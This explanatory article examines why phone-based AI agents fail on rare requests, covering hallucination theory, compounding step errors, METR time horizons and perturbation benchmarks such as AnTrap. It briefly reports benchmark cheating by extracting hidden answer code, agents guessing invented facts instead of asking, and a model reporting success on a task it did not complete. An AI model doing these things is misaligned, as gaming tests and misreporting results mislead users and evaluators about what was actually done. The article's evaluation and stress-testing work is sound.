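Rare wording doesn't always have this effect. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) tested whether open models, including the recent Gemma 4, preferred a grammatical sentence to a slightly different ungrammatical one. The test set has 1,000 such pairs for each of 67 points of grammar, and comes in three versions that range from common words to extremely rare ones. The rarest words occur about once in 6 to 60 million words of text.

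The probability that the models gave to whole sentences fell steeply as the words became rarer, but their accuracy in choosing between the two sentences fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points between the common and the rarest words, from a starting level of 76% to 79%. This is a problem for using likelihood to measure distance from familiar text, because it indicated a large distance where accuracy had barely fallen.

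The losses were largest where a choice depended on a fact about one word. "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" is grammatical, while the same sentence with "lolled" is not, and a model can get this right only if it has learned how "loll" is used. Where a visible ending determined the answer, as in agreement between singular and plural, even the rarest words caused no loss. So a general rule seems to carry over to unfamiliar items much better than knowledge learned item by item.

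The test involves choosing between sentences, not operating apps, so its results should be applied to agents with caution. It does suggest a useful distinction between rare inputs that a general procedure can handle and those that require specific knowledge. An unusual surname should not stop an agent from sending a message, because the procedure is the same for every name. A button labelled "Hold" is riskier, because it reserves a book in a library app and puts the caller on hold in a phone app. The agent has to know what that particular button does or find out.

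### Familiar operations in new combinations

Many rare requests are new combinations of ordinary parts. For example, someone might expect the assistant to reschedule a parcel's delivery and also change its address. Zhao and colleagues tested whether models can combine operations in this way.

Researchers built DataAlchemy, an artificial world where the only tasks are operations on strings of letters. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR. Another moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. The researchers trained small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in each model's training data. The models had to write out the intermediate steps before the answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning.

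The models got 100% exactly right when tested on the combinations of operations used in training. In one experiment, the training data included the letter shift applied twice and the shift and rotation combined in both orders, but never the rotation applied twice. On that missing combination, only 0.01% of the full solutions were exactly right, although the model had seen the rotation itself many times. In another test, a model trained on one order of the two operations got every answer right for the reverse order, but its intermediate steps were wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order, so the model could repeat the steps it had learned and still produce the right string.

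These failures are striking, but there are reasons not to apply the percentages to a commercial assistant. The score counts a solution as wrong if a single letter is off, and a softer measure of overlap was about 0.69 out of 1 for the missing combination. The models were also trained only on a few letter operations, so they had little opportunity to learn how operations combine in general. A commercial model has been trained on millions of procedures in text and code. Zhao and colleagues found similar trends when they fine-tuned (gave further training to) two larger language models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, but those tests also used the artificial tasks.

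The models learned the missing combination quickly when it made up about 15 in every 100,000 training examples. Adding data therefore works very well once somebody knows which data to add. A company can use this approach for a well-known app's new checkout page, but it is little help with a combination that no one at the company has thought of or found in a log.

### Facts with no pattern behind them

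Some facts cannot be worked out from anything else a model knows. Birthdays are the standard example, because one person's birthday can't be inferred from another's. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a lower limit on how often certain base models must get such facts wrong, even if every statement in their training data is true. Base models have completed only the first phase of training, in which they learn to imitate text.

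The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Some questions will be about people whose birthdays were not in the training data. The Good-Turing estimate puts their share at roughly the singleton rate, the number of people whose birthday appears exactly once divided by the number of birthday statements.
2. For these people, nothing in the data favours the correct date over the 364 others, so a guess is nearly always wrong.
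3. A base model has learned to state dates about as readily as its training text does. It therefore guesses.
4. The model's error rate is then at least about the singleton rate.

The model may remember a birthday it has seen once perfectly well. The errors come from the birthdays it has never seen.

The exact result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

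where s is the singleton rate, W is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures how far the model has departed from imitating its data. It compares the total probability that the model and the data give to the answers the model considers likely.

With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and ten million examples, the subtractions are 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points, so the model's error rate must be at least 15.3% minus δ. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 90 percentage points, and the formula gives no guarantee. Kalai and colleagues also show that one method does about as well as the limit allows, so for large N the singleton rate is close to the lowest error rate a faithful imitator can achieve.

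A more general result underlies this one and links producing statements to judging them. Suppose there are E possible errors and V valid statements. We can use any model as a judge by accepting each statement to which it assigns a probability above 1/E. We then test the judge on a mixture of half valid statements, drawn as in training, and half random errors.

Each error that the judge accepts takes up more than 1/E of the model's output. So the share of errors accepted can't exceed the probability that the model itself produces one of them. The judge also rejects some true statements, namely those below the threshold. If δ is zero, the model gives the same total probability to everything below the threshold as the training data does. Valid statements can account for at most V/E of that, and the rest must be errors. Adding the two parts gives

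error rate ≥ 2 × (the judge's rate of mistakes) − V/E − δ

A judge can't distinguish an unseen person's true birthday from a false one, so it is wrong about half the time on such people. Doubling that gives an error rate near 100%.

### Why saying "I don't know" escapes the limit

A model that answered "I don't know" about every unseen person would make none of these errors. It would no longer imitate its training text, which states dates for such people, so δ would be large and the right-hand side of the formula could fall to zero. In the example above, a model with no errors would need a δ of at least 15.3 percentage points. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial program of this kind, which has a fixed list of answers and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that false answers are inevitable in a finished product, though people often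 cite it as if it did.

Later training could teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer, but most tests that developers use give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

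They propose telling the model how confident it must be to answer and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 90% the penalty is 9 points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, and the model should abstain. If the chance of being right is 95%, the expected score is +0.5, and the model should answer.

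Abstaining also has drawbacks. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about terms and entities that don't exist. The models wrongly supplied a meaning 33.4% of the time, but failed only 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing existed. Among the six main models, the rate of invented content ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. But models that declined more often on invented concepts also tended to decline more often on real ones, so part of their apparent caution was a general reluctance to answer.

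A device agent often meets patternless facts, such as a gym's guest code, the name of the user's dentist or the flat number of a friend who has just moved. If the gym code is in an email, the agent can copy it. If it isn't, the agent should ask, but an agent that has learned from tests that reward guessing may instead type something that looks like a code. The birthday argument does not apply to working out when to leave for the airport, because a rule gives the answer.

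### What reasoning training changes

The strongest evidence that a model's abilities can extend beyond its training data comes from reasoning models, which spend time working through a problem. Developers train them partly by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check, so the models practice finding solutions as well as imitating text.

Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the letter D in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, spelled out the word, checked each letter and found one D. Assuming the two models had similar training data, the improvement came from the procedure.

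In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of their earlier study with a preview of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On rare versions of the tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first, o1 did far better than the older models. It also did about as well on these as on the common versions. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model can only answer by relying on similarity to frequent examples.

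Frequency affected accuracy again when the tasks were harder. When all the words began with the same letter, sorting them into reverse alphabetical order was again less accurate than ordinary sorting. Even where accuracy was nearly equal, o1 sometimes produced more intermediate text for the rare version. It made first-letter acronyms with 100% accuracy and second-letter ones with 99.9%, but produced far more intermediate text for the second-letter ones.

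Unlikely answers remained a weakness. In the cipher task, o1 scored 92% when the correct answer was a highly probable sentence and 47% when it was a very improbable one, compared with 51% and 13% for GPT-4. The failure rate fell sixfold for probable answers, from 49% to 8%, but only from 87% to 53% for improbable ones. Both improved a great deal, but improbable answers made up a larger share of the remaining failures.

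This was a preview model from September 2024, so its scores are no guide to how well current models perform. But new versions may continue to reduce failures more on common cases than on rare ones.

### What looking things up changes

Giving a model search can improve its accuracy on factual questions more than making it larger. When Kandpal and colleagues gave the GPT-Neo models the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer, accuracy rose sharply, especially on rare facts. The models then did best on the facts with the fewest training documents, as people had, which reversed the models' usual pattern. When the researchers instead used an ordinary keyword search to pick three passages, which might not contain the answer, the models still improved at every level of frequency, again mostly on rare facts.

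The search step was itself slightly worse for rare facts, and on a phone this step may become the main difficulty. An assistant with an index of the user's mail does not need to have seen the brother-in-law's "sorted!!" email in training, but it does need to find that email and choose it over an older booking that matches the query better. A model that answers wrongly with the correct passage in front of it has made a reading error, but if the search returns the wrong passage, the model will produce the wrong booking however well it reads. Someone predicting failures should therefore ask, for each rare case, whether the agent can look up the necessary fact and how many similar but wrong facts it could find in the same places.

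### From new puzzles to unusual errands

Puzzle tests such as the ARC-AGI series are designed to measure generalisation directly by setting problems that the solver should not have seen before. A model that solves one has done more than retrieve a stored answer, so success is evidence against the strict form of the first premise. o1's success on rare task variants is evidence against it for the same reason.

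How far this applies to phones depends on the task. Some unusual requests are a lot like puzzles. If a user wants to split a restaurant bill in three currencies, with one guest paying only for drinks, the relevant rules are in the request and the numbers are on the receipt. A model that is good at new puzzles should be good at this, even if nobody has made that exact request before.

"Send Sam the address for Saturday" may be much harder, although every word in it is common. The user may know three people called Sam and have two events on Saturday. If the messages don't show which Sam the user means, skill at puzzles won't help the agent work it out, and it should ask. Everyday requests often leave out a fact needed to complete them, which puzzles normally don't, and the agent has to notice that it is missing.

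Puzzles are also selected for difficulty, so scores on them have no fixed relation to the mix of requests in an operational profile. A model could fail half of a puzzle set and still handle nearly every unusual errand, because most errands need far less ingenuity. Even a model that solves the whole set could fail often on a local taxi app whose "Confirm" button only saves a draft. High puzzle scores are a reason to expect fewer failures when an unusual request supplies its own rules. They are much weaker evidence of how a model will handle hidden facts, misleading labels and ambiguous names, so evaluators have to count and test those separately.

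## Predicting how errors build up during a task on a device

A task on a phone requires many decisions in a row, and usually all of them have to be right. One mistake, such as misreading a button or choosing the wrong contact named Sam, can make the whole task fail. A model that rarely makes a mistake at any one step can therefore still fail often at whole tasks.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and an error at one step doesn't affect the others. If any error ruins the task, then

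chance of completing the task = p^n

If every step must succeed and errors are independent, an agent with 99% step accuracy completes 0.99^20, or 82%, of 20-step tasks, so nearly one in five fails. To complete 99% of these tasks, the agent would need a step accuracy of 99.95%, or one error in about 2,000 steps.

If one of the 20 steps brings up an unusual screen that the agent handles correctly only 60% of the time, the chance of completing the task falls to 0.99^19 × 0.6, or about 50%. Adding 50 ordinary steps to the task would lower the chance by about the same amount.

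Longer tasks are also more likely to include an unusual screen. If such screens appear at one step in twenty, 64% of 20-step tasks include at least one (1 − 0.95^20). A condition can therefore be rare among steps and still affect most tasks, so an operational profile has to state whether its frequencies are per step or per task.

The same rule gives the longest task that an agent can manage. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the number of steps H that an agent completes with probability s:

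H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent with a step accuracy of 99% has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. Raising its step accuracy to 99.9% gives it the same chance of completing a task ten times as long (693 steps), but a test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point.

### Where the product rule goes wrong

The rule assumes that all steps are equally hard, that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects itself, but none of these assumptions is quite true of a device agent.

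If steps differ in difficulty, using their average accuracy makes the forecast too optimistic. In the example with the unusual screen, the average is 97.05%, which gives a 55% chance of success (0.9705^20) instead of the correct 50%. It is better to estimate the accuracy of the unusual steps separately, then multiply the accuracies of all the steps.

Correlated errors usually let an agent complete more tasks than it would if its errors were independent. Suppose an agent carries out 20-step tasks and never errs on nine tasks in ten, but each step of the remaining tasks succeeds only 90% of the time. Its average step accuracy is 99%, and it completes 91% of tasks, compared with 82% if every step had the same 99% chance of success. However, it fails 88% of the harder tasks, so a user who often needs one of them will find the assistant almost useless for it.

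Repeated tests suggest that real failures cluster like this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs each of its software tasks six times. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, among tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of METR's data in which all runs of a task ended the same way 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Asking again, as SlashGear's writer did with Siri, helps only with tasks where the outcome varies.

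The product rule also underestimates the chance of success when an agent can recover from its errors. If an agent notices and undoes half of its errors, its effective error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the chance of completing 20 steps rises from 82% to 90%. But it has to notice the error while it can still undo it. It can back out of the wrong menu with a tap or two, but if it sends a message to the wrong person, that person may read it before the agent notices.

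Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models were much better at adapting to a mistake instead of repeating the same action. The agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information themselves. Phone apps often give feedback, such as a red outline around an empty field, but they can't flag a valid address that belongs to a different Sam from the one the user meant.

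### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent that copies the wrong date from an email may do every later step correctly and still book the wrong day. Sinha and colleagues instead studied whether a model's mistakes make it more likely to make new ones.

In one experiment, models received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model was given a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the two smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. Yet even the best model, the open model Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

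To find out why, the researchers changed the record of each model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the whole record was correct, which is a known effect of long inputs. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this further drop self-conditioning. They attribute it to models learning to continue text in the most likely way, since another error is a likely continuation after a run of errors.

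Increasing model size mostly solved the problem with long inputs, but even models with over 200 billion parameters did worse when their earlier answers contained errors. Asking a model to check its own answers only partly fixed this. Removing the earlier answers from its input helped, and so did training it to reason. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did equally well on turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all correct or all wrong.

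Reasoning also greatly increased how many steps a model could complete in a single turn. When Sinha and colleagues asked models to add many numbers this way, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432. By the product rule, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps.

Operating apps is much less predictable than adding numbers, since a screen may offer dozens of possible actions. But Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including one on online shopping. Anyone judging a device agent should therefore check whether its model reasons at each step and how much of its own history it rereads. Keeping that history short limits self-conditioning, but the agent may then lose track of steps it has already completed, such as adding milk to a shopping cart.

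### The half-life model

Counting steps is awkward when comparing tasks, because one agent may need three actions where another needs ten. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, instead measured a task by how long a person would take to do it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that human time. This is the product rule with minutes in place of steps, and it gives

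chance of completing a task of length t = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 84% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 25% of two-hour tasks. Doubling the length squares the chance of success. For an 80% chance the task must be about a third as long as the half-life, and for 99% about a seventieth.

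Ord compared this curve with METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research. It fit them about as well as METR's own curve, which has two adjustable numbers instead of one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a half-life of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% success rate on 19-minute tasks. METR's estimate for the same rate was 15 minutes. Ord judged the fit by eye and called for a formal statistical test.

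The model fitted people badly. Human testers succeeded on about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half, and on more than 20% of those lasting 12 hours. Ord's paper gives the model's prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the prediction should be about 0.4%. The poor fit may be because people are better at repairing earlier mistakes, or because the data mix people of different abilities and the most able account for most of the successes on long tasks.

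Ord has since stopped assuming a constant failure rate. A new analysis of METR's data used the Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, that describes how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord, 2026) reports k values of about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans. Every model's value was significantly below 1, so the half-life model, which assumes a constant rate, underestimates success on long tasks and overestimates it on short ones, which include most phone errands.

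A mixture of easy and hard tasks would make the failure rate fall over time even if the agent became no more dependable as it got further into a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant 50% chance of failing in each ten-minute period, and the other half have a constant 1% chance. Across all tasks, 25.5% fail in the first ten minutes. In the sixth period, only 2.6% of the tasks still running fail, because nearly all of them are easy ones.

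Ruiqi Zhao shows mathematically that success curves like METR's can't distinguish these explanations, but that repeated runs can help. If the failure rate within a task is constant, an assistant that attempts a one-hour task twice should succeed both times as often as it succeeds at a two-hour task once. If it succeeds at both one-hour runs more often than at the two-hour task, the failure rate rises with task length.

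When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no estimate clearly pointed to a falling rate. For five leading models in the older of two data releases, the estimates pointed to a rising rate, but in the newer release that result disappeared for tasks with measured human times. The analysis is a single-author preprint and relies on several assumptions that can't be tested with the data, including that hard tasks are equally common at every length. Even a rising rate might only mean that longer tasks are harder per minute. Still, success in the first ten steps is not a good reason to relax supervision.

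### What time horizons imply for short errands

METR summarises an agent's ability by its time horizon, the length of task that the agent is predicted to complete with a given probability. Task length is measured by the time a human expert needs. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% probability and 25 minutes at 80%, according to figures from METR's report quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) on the forum LessWrong.

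For the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% horizon (the length of task a model completes 80% of the time) was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. Both doubled about every seven months, so the ratio between them stayed about the same. At that pace, models would reach 80% success on tasks of a given length 14 to 18 months after reaching 50%.

Neither published horizon gives the failure rate on a one-minute task. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Extending curves fitted to long tasks can't replace that measurement. The table extends three such curves for GPT-5. The half-life model uses only the 50% horizon, and the other two use both published horizons.

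| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Failure rate on a one-minute task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life model | 44 minutes | 2 minutes | 0.5% |
| METR's curve (log-logistic) | 25 minutes | 29 seconds | 1.8% |
| Weibull curve | 25 minutes | 14 seconds | 2.6% |

The curves for one model differ fivefold on the kind of task a phone owner cares about. Ord similarly concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

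METR's tasks also differ from phone errands in that they are mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with complete instructions and automatic scoring. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including computer use, though with less robust data for many of the tests. METR found that horizons grew similarly in these areas but differed in length, and it expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

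The latest models are hard to measure on METR's scale. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A month later, METR reported in *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that the model's horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks. Models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

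Time horizons measured on real work are much shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) puts the 80% horizon for research tasks at about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, compared with four hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's chart. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. These figures are a commentator's reading of the two companies' data, and the companies' researchers presumably give their agents harder tasks than ordering groceries.

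The OpenAI data also show the limits of predicting failure from task length. *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The half-life model squares the success rate when task length doubles, so it predicts only 21% for the longer group. The kind of work made a bigger difference than length, with success at 79% for monitoring the training of models and 25% for writing some of the code that runs them. For a device agent, too, whether a task involves an unfamiliar bank's app is probably a better predictor of failure than how long the task takes.

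### Finding the right personal data

Many phone tasks depend on facts found only in the user's own data, and each fact the agent has to find is another chance to fail. If a task needs three such facts and the agent finds each correctly 95% of the time, it has all three 86% of the time. If the task also takes 20 steps that each succeed 99% of the time, needing those facts lowers the chance of completing it from 82% to 70%.

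Finding the right item is harder when the device holds more items like it. Imagine that an agent is looking for a booking, and that each other email about flights has a 2% chance of looking like a better match. If these chances are independent, the agent picks the right email 90% of the time with five such emails and 55% of the time with thirty. Real emails are not independent, but the agent will still find the task harder in the mailbox of someone who flies every week than in that of someone who flies once a year. It may do much better than in either mailbox when a tester fills a new phone with a dozen tidy messages.

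Phrases such as "my usual" can be ambiguous even when the agent finds every relevant record. Suppose a café app's order history shows twelve flat whites, five cappuccinos and three large office orders. The flat white is the obvious choice, unless it is Monday and the office orders were all on Mondays. "The same as last time" is also ambiguous if the last order was a mistake that the user cancelled. The agent has to infer which pattern the user means, and the app will accept any of the three orders.

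Because Apple doesn't train its models on customers' private data, a model first processes a particular person's mailbox or calendar when that person uses the assistant. Apple can't test the model on that data beforehand either, so an oddity in it can cause the same failure repeatedly. For example, if a couple share a calendar and both enter their dentist appointments as "Dentist", the agent may mix up the appointments every time.

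OpenAI's new benchmark of everyday tasks covers some of this. Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports that OpenAI surveyed around 4,000 people, then had about 100 users write down tasks, the personal context they would give the model and the criteria for success. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 49.3%, and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scored 80%. Astra scored between 90.4% and 98% on three named tasks, such as planning meals for a parent with diabetes, so it must have scored considerably lower on some of the others.

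The benchmark's overall score combines a model's ability to apply context from earlier chats with other skills, such as navigating websites. Context that a user has written out for the model is also easier to use than a fact that the model has to find among thousands of messages. A more direct test would run each task twice, once with the needed fact in the request and once with the fact only in the user's data. If the success rate falls from 95% to 80%, having to find the fact lowers it by 15 percentage points.

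### What small size and compression cost

Models that run on a phone have to be small, and small models can appear more reliable in short tests than they are. Sinha and colleagues found that models with 8 and 32 billion parameters were both nearly perfect on the first turn, but the larger one stayed accurate for far more turns. On-device models are often smaller than either. Kandpal and colleagues found that smaller models also recall fewer rare facts, so a model on a phone depends more on looking things up.

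Developers also compress models through quantization, which stores each parameter less precisely. A parameter commonly takes up 16 bits. With 4 bits, it can take only 16 possible values. If these run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a parameter of 0.234 becomes 0.2. A model with 3 billion parameters then needs about 1.5 gigabytes instead of 6. In quantization-aware training, the developer simulates this rounding while the model is still learning, so that its parameters can adjust to the errors.

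Apple used this method and reports that it compressed its models substantially "while maintaining high accuracy". Its published results compare new models with old ones, rather than the same models before and after compression. For example, human graders preferred AFM 3 Core's text answers on 45.6% of prompts and its 2025 predecessor's on 23.3%. A new model could easily do better in that comparison even if rounding had made it less accurate on rare requests.

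Compression could plausibly make the assistant less reliable on rare inputs, because rounding slightly changes the probabilities that the model gives to its possible actions. A small change makes no difference if the model gives the right button 97%, but it can reverse the choice if the right button has 41% and a wrong one has 39%. Such close calls are probably more common on unfamiliar screens. The loss would be hard to see in an average. If compression raised the failure rate by 5 percentage points on the rarest tenth of requests and had no effect on the rest, the overall rate would rise by only half a point.

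This argument is based on how models work rather than on measurements, and the size of the effect may vary between models and compression methods. A developer could check it by giving the same rare requests to the compressed and uncompressed versions of a model and counting those that only the uncompressed version gets right. Comparing total scores is not enough, because newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones.

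Small models can do well on a narrow set of functions if they have trained on them. Google's *FunctionGemma* describes a model with 270 million parameters that turns spoken-style commands, such as "Add John to my contacts" or "Turn on the flashlight", into function calls. Fine-tuning raised its score on Google's Mobile Actions test from 58% to 85%, a large improvement for a model less than a tenth the size of AFM 3 Core.

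Google measured this 85% accuracy on examples held out of the fine-tuning, so the model cannot simply have memorised the test. But held-out examples from the same dataset probably resemble the training examples much more than long-tail requests do. An accuracy of 85% is also low for requests with several parts. If a request needed three calls and each independently had an 85% chance of being right, the model would complete it 61% of the time.

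A small model can also call the wrong function when two are similar. On a phone, for example, it might add a calendar event instead of a reminder with a date. *A Guide to Fine-Tuning FunctionGemma* (Ji, 2026) shows developers how to train that model further to choose between similar functions.

Google suggests letting the small model handle common commands on the device and pass complex ones to a larger model. This limits the drawbacks of using a small model, provided that it passes on the requests it can't handle. But some rare requests look simple. "Cancel my ten o'clock" sounds like a common calendar command, but if the ten o'clock is a hospital appointment, deleting the calendar entry does not cancel it. A small model could delete the entry and report success without passing the request to the larger one.

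## Testing the assistant under unusual conditions

Testers can measure how well an assistant copes with unusual screens and untidy data by creating them on purpose and counting the failures. Researchers do this with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. Early phone benchmarks gave agents a clean phone on which nothing went wrong. Newer ones add disturbances such as pop-ups, frozen screens and taps that land in the wrong place. Agents do noticeably worse under these conditions, while people do almost as well as before.

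### How a phone benchmark works

Most phone benchmarks run on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone on an ordinary computer. The tester can wipe the emulated phone after every attempt, run several copies at once and let an agent send messages without contacting real people.

Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues (2024), in *AndroidWorld*, describe a benchmark of this kind that later ones have built on. It has 116 tasks in 20 apps, such as adding a calendar event or texting a note to a phone number. Each attempt has four stages:

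1. **Reset.** Software returns an emulated Pixel 6 to a known state, with the same version of Android and of every app, and sets the clock to 15 October 2023 at 15:34.
2. **Set-up.** It picks the details of the task at random, such as the title, date and length of the event, and loads any data the task needs.
3. **Attempt.** The agent gets the request and operates the phone. It can usually take up to twice as many steps as a person needed.
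4. **Check.** A program inspects the phone's files, databases and settings. For a calendar event, it looks in the calendar's database for an entry with the right details.

Because the program checks only the end state, the agent can reach it through any series of steps, including one with a few mistakes. But the program misses any error it wasn't written to detect. If it checks only that the right text message exists, it will pass an agent that first sent the same message to the wrong person.

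In 2024, the best agent that Rawles and colleagues tested completed 30.6% of the tasks, compared with 80.0% for people. In September 2026, the developer H Company reported 85.1% for its model Holo4-27B, averaged over two to four runs. This is the highest of the nine scores listed on the website llmreference, though other developers had claimed more than 90% a year earlier. Developers run these tests themselves, and nobody checks the results independently. OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks, does have verified scores. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results, listed an agent from Intelligence Indeed in first place in August with 90.2%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%.

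An assistant that scores 85% on AndroidWorld may succeed at a different share of what its owner asks. The benchmark's apps are either open-source or part of Android, and none needs a login, so it leaves out apps for banking, taxis and food delivery. Every task counts equally, however rarely anyone would ask for it, and nothing interrupts the assistant while it works.

### How clean tests can mislead

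Even without interruptions, the random details of a task affect the result. When Rawles and colleagues ran their agent on the whole benchmark with three different sets of details, it scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%. On an older phone model with an older version of Android, it scored 28.4%, which is within that range.

One study ran selected tasks 20 times each. With one fixed set of details, the agent never managed to add an expense or edit a note. When the details varied, it succeeded at both fairly often. A tester who used only the fixed set would have concluded that the agent could not do either task.

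A benchmark that starts each task from exactly the same state every time has a more serious weakness, because a script can score well on it without reading the screen. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recorded the taps and keystrokes from a leading model's successful attempts and wrote a script of about one megabyte that repeated them. On OSWorld, the script scored 71.1%, compared with 70.6% for the model. On MobileWorld, a phone benchmark, the script scored 41.5% and the model scored 32.7%.

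The script can beat the model because it needs only one success per task to copy. If the model succeeds at a task with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a phone behaves identically on every run, replaying a recorded success always works. A script that replays the best of a model's k attempts therefore has an expected score equal to the model's pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a model that succeeds half the time, a script copied from the best of five attempts has an expected score of 97%.

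D'Oro and colleagues at Meta built DigiWorld, a benchmark that varies each app's data and appearance and the screen on which the task begins. The script's score fell to 6.9% on DigiWorld, while the model scored 45.7%. A high score on fixed starting states can't rule out that a commercial model has memorised the benchmark, though these results don't show that any has. Developers may also have trained on very similar tasks. AndroidWorld's random details give it some protection, although D'Oro and colleagues rate its variety as only partly sufficient.

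### Disturbing a task without making it impossible

A perturbation is a deliberate change to the wording, screen or tools that leaves the task solvable. For example, a tester might cover a ride app's booking form with an update notice that has a "Close" button. The agent can still book the ride, so it should be scored on whether it does. Deleting the only email that gives the flight time is not a perturbation, because no agent could then work out when the car should come. That test is also worth running, but the agent should pass if it stops and asks.

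D'Oro and colleagues propose automatically checking that every version of a task is possible, that its details fit the data already on the phone, and that it is not complete before the agent starts. For example, "Turn on Wi-Fi" is a poor test of tapping skills if Wi-Fi is already on. Without these checks, a tester who generates thousands of versions will count some impossible tasks as the agent's failures and some already finished ones as its successes.

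*Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents AnTrap, the most detailed test of disturbances on phones so far. AnTrap has 236 tasks, 116 from AndroidWorld and 120 new ones. A program placed between the agent and the phone can change a screenshot before the model receives it, or a tap before the phone receives it, while the request and the final check stay the same.

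Several rules give the agent a fair chance to recover. The program has a 16% chance of triggering a trap at each step, up to one trap per attempt. Traps can occur only in the first 80% of the normal step allowance, and the agent gets 15% more steps than that allowance. Human reviewers also checked whether the original task was possible, whether it was still possible with the trap, and whether the trap could plausibly happen on a real phone. Of the tasks they examined, 91% met all three conditions, and the researchers revised the rest.

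### The ten traps in AnTrap

To decide what to simulate, Gan and colleagues first ran three agents on 600 everyday tasks in more than 30 apps on real phones. They read the recordings step by step and sorted the problems into ten types across four layers. The state layer covers what is on the screen, the thinking layer covers how the model interprets the screen, and the action layer covers what the phone does with the model's choice. Problems in the round layer can last for several steps.

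| Layer | Trap | What the program does | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | No trap | Nothing | 74.2% | 72.9% |
| State | Interruption | Shows a permission request, dialog, notification or full-screen advertisement | 64.8% | 61.9% |
| State | Hidden content | Blurs or covers part of the screenshot | 66.1% | 68.6% |
| Thinking | Outdated view | Gives the model a screenshot from three steps earlier | 66.9% | 60.2% |
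| Thinking | False labels | Changes the text on buttons, such as "Save" to "Delete" | 72.0% | 62.7% |
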